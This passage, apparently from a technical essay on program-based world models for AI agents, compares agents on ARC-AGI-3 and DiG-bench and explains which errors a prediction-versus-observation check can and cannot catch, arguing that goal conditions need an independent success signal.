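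A reward of 0 shows that a condition is wrong but not how to correct it. In the game cn04, the player has to fit pieces together. The version of *OPINE-World* without guided exploration inferred that seven connectors on one piece had to coincide with seven on the others. It lined up all seven, received no reward, and noted that the idea was false. About 40 actions later, it built the same arrangement again. Its score of 47.6% for the game matches completing four of the six levels efficiently, so it apparently never solved the fifth.

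Zeng and colleagues describe a solution to what seems to be the same level. Their agent also paired seven connectors with seven others, but it required that the pieces' bodies not overlap. The failed attempts probably lacked this requirement. The *OPINE-World* agent had listed an arrangement without overlap among the things it hadn't tried.

Inferring a condition is much easier if the agent can get feedback often. Zeng and colleagues also tested their agent on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. In one game, the agent has to find out which strings of the letters a to d the game accepts. It can ask about any string before it takes a quiz.

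It first guessed that accepted strings end in "a", but the game rejected "ba", so the condition was too lax. It then also required the string to start with "a", but the game accepted "ac", so the new condition was too strict. Its third guess was that a string needs more a's than b's. After twelve questions in all, it answered all eight quiz questions correctly. An ARC-AGI-3 agent can't ask such questions, so it has to reach a state by playing to find out whether that state wins.

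### Errors that the comparison misses

By the time the agent sees a mismatch, it has already taken the action. This did no harm in LS20, where the agent could have changed its plan after the first step, but in the MiniGrid room with lava, the first wrong step ends the episode. Losing is less serious in ARC-AGI-3 because the player can restart the level with one action. The games also change only when the player moves, so stopping to repair a program is always safe. A car on a motorway can't stop in the same way, so it needs a safe backup controller to take over when a monitor fails.

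The comparison also can't reveal errors in variables that the agent doesn't observe. If the agent scratches the green box while picking it up but no variable records scratches, the predicted and observed states still match. A hidden variable becomes noticeable only if it affects something visible. The games in *OPINE-World* are deterministic, so if the same action has different effects in what looks like the same situation, the agent infers that its program is missing a variable.

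Even a visible variable goes unchecked if the agent excludes it from the comparison. Some ARC-AGI-3 games show a timer that changes after every action in a way that is hard to predict exactly. To avoid constant mismatches, *OPINE-World* lets the program exclude such a display if it is a narrow strip. The agent then gets no warning from that strip if its program is wrong about how much time is left.

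Perception errors can cancel out in the same way. If a camera system reports a grey box as green both before and after the agent picks it up, the observation matches the prediction.

Finally, the comparison doesn't test the goal condition. It compares T̂(s, a) with the observed next state, and neither involves Ĝ. Two agents with the same transition function but different goal conditions would find the same mismatches if they took the same actions. ModelPlex has the same limitation. Its monitors test whether the car behaves like the model α, but they can't show that the engineers chose the wrong safety condition P.

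### Why success needs its own signal

An agent that has finished its plan can evaluate the goal condition again on the state it observes. This detects errors in the transition function, but not in the condition or in the agent's perception. To detect those, it needs a signal of success that doesn't depend on its own condition, program or sensors. The table compares the three kinds of evidence for the instruction "pick up the green box":

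| What is wrong | Condition true in the predicted final state | Condition true in the observed final state | Independent signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | True | True | Success |
| The program lets the agent through a locked door | True | False | No success |
| The condition accepts a green key | True | True | No success |
| The camera reports a grey box as green | True | True | No success |

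Without the last column, the first, third and fourth rows look the same.

In WorldCoder's experiments and in ARC-AGI-3, the environment reports whether the agent has succeeded. If the agent predicts success and the environment doesn't report it, the goal condition is too lax. If the environment reports success that the agent didn't predict, the condition is too strict. A correctly predicted success is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the condition was right in that case.

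The success signal also has to represent what the person wants. In a game it does so by definition, because the game's rules define winning. A household robot told to put a hot egg in the fridge receives no such signal. It can record thousands of transitions and use them to correct its rules for doors, eggs and microwaves, but its first draft of the goal condition stays unchanged.

Other sources can partly fill this gap. A thermometer could confirm that the egg is hot without relying on the program's record. The person could look in the fridge and say whether this is what they wanted, but only after the robot had acted. A language model could judge the result from a photograph, but if the same model wrote the goal condition, it may misread the instruction in the same way both times.
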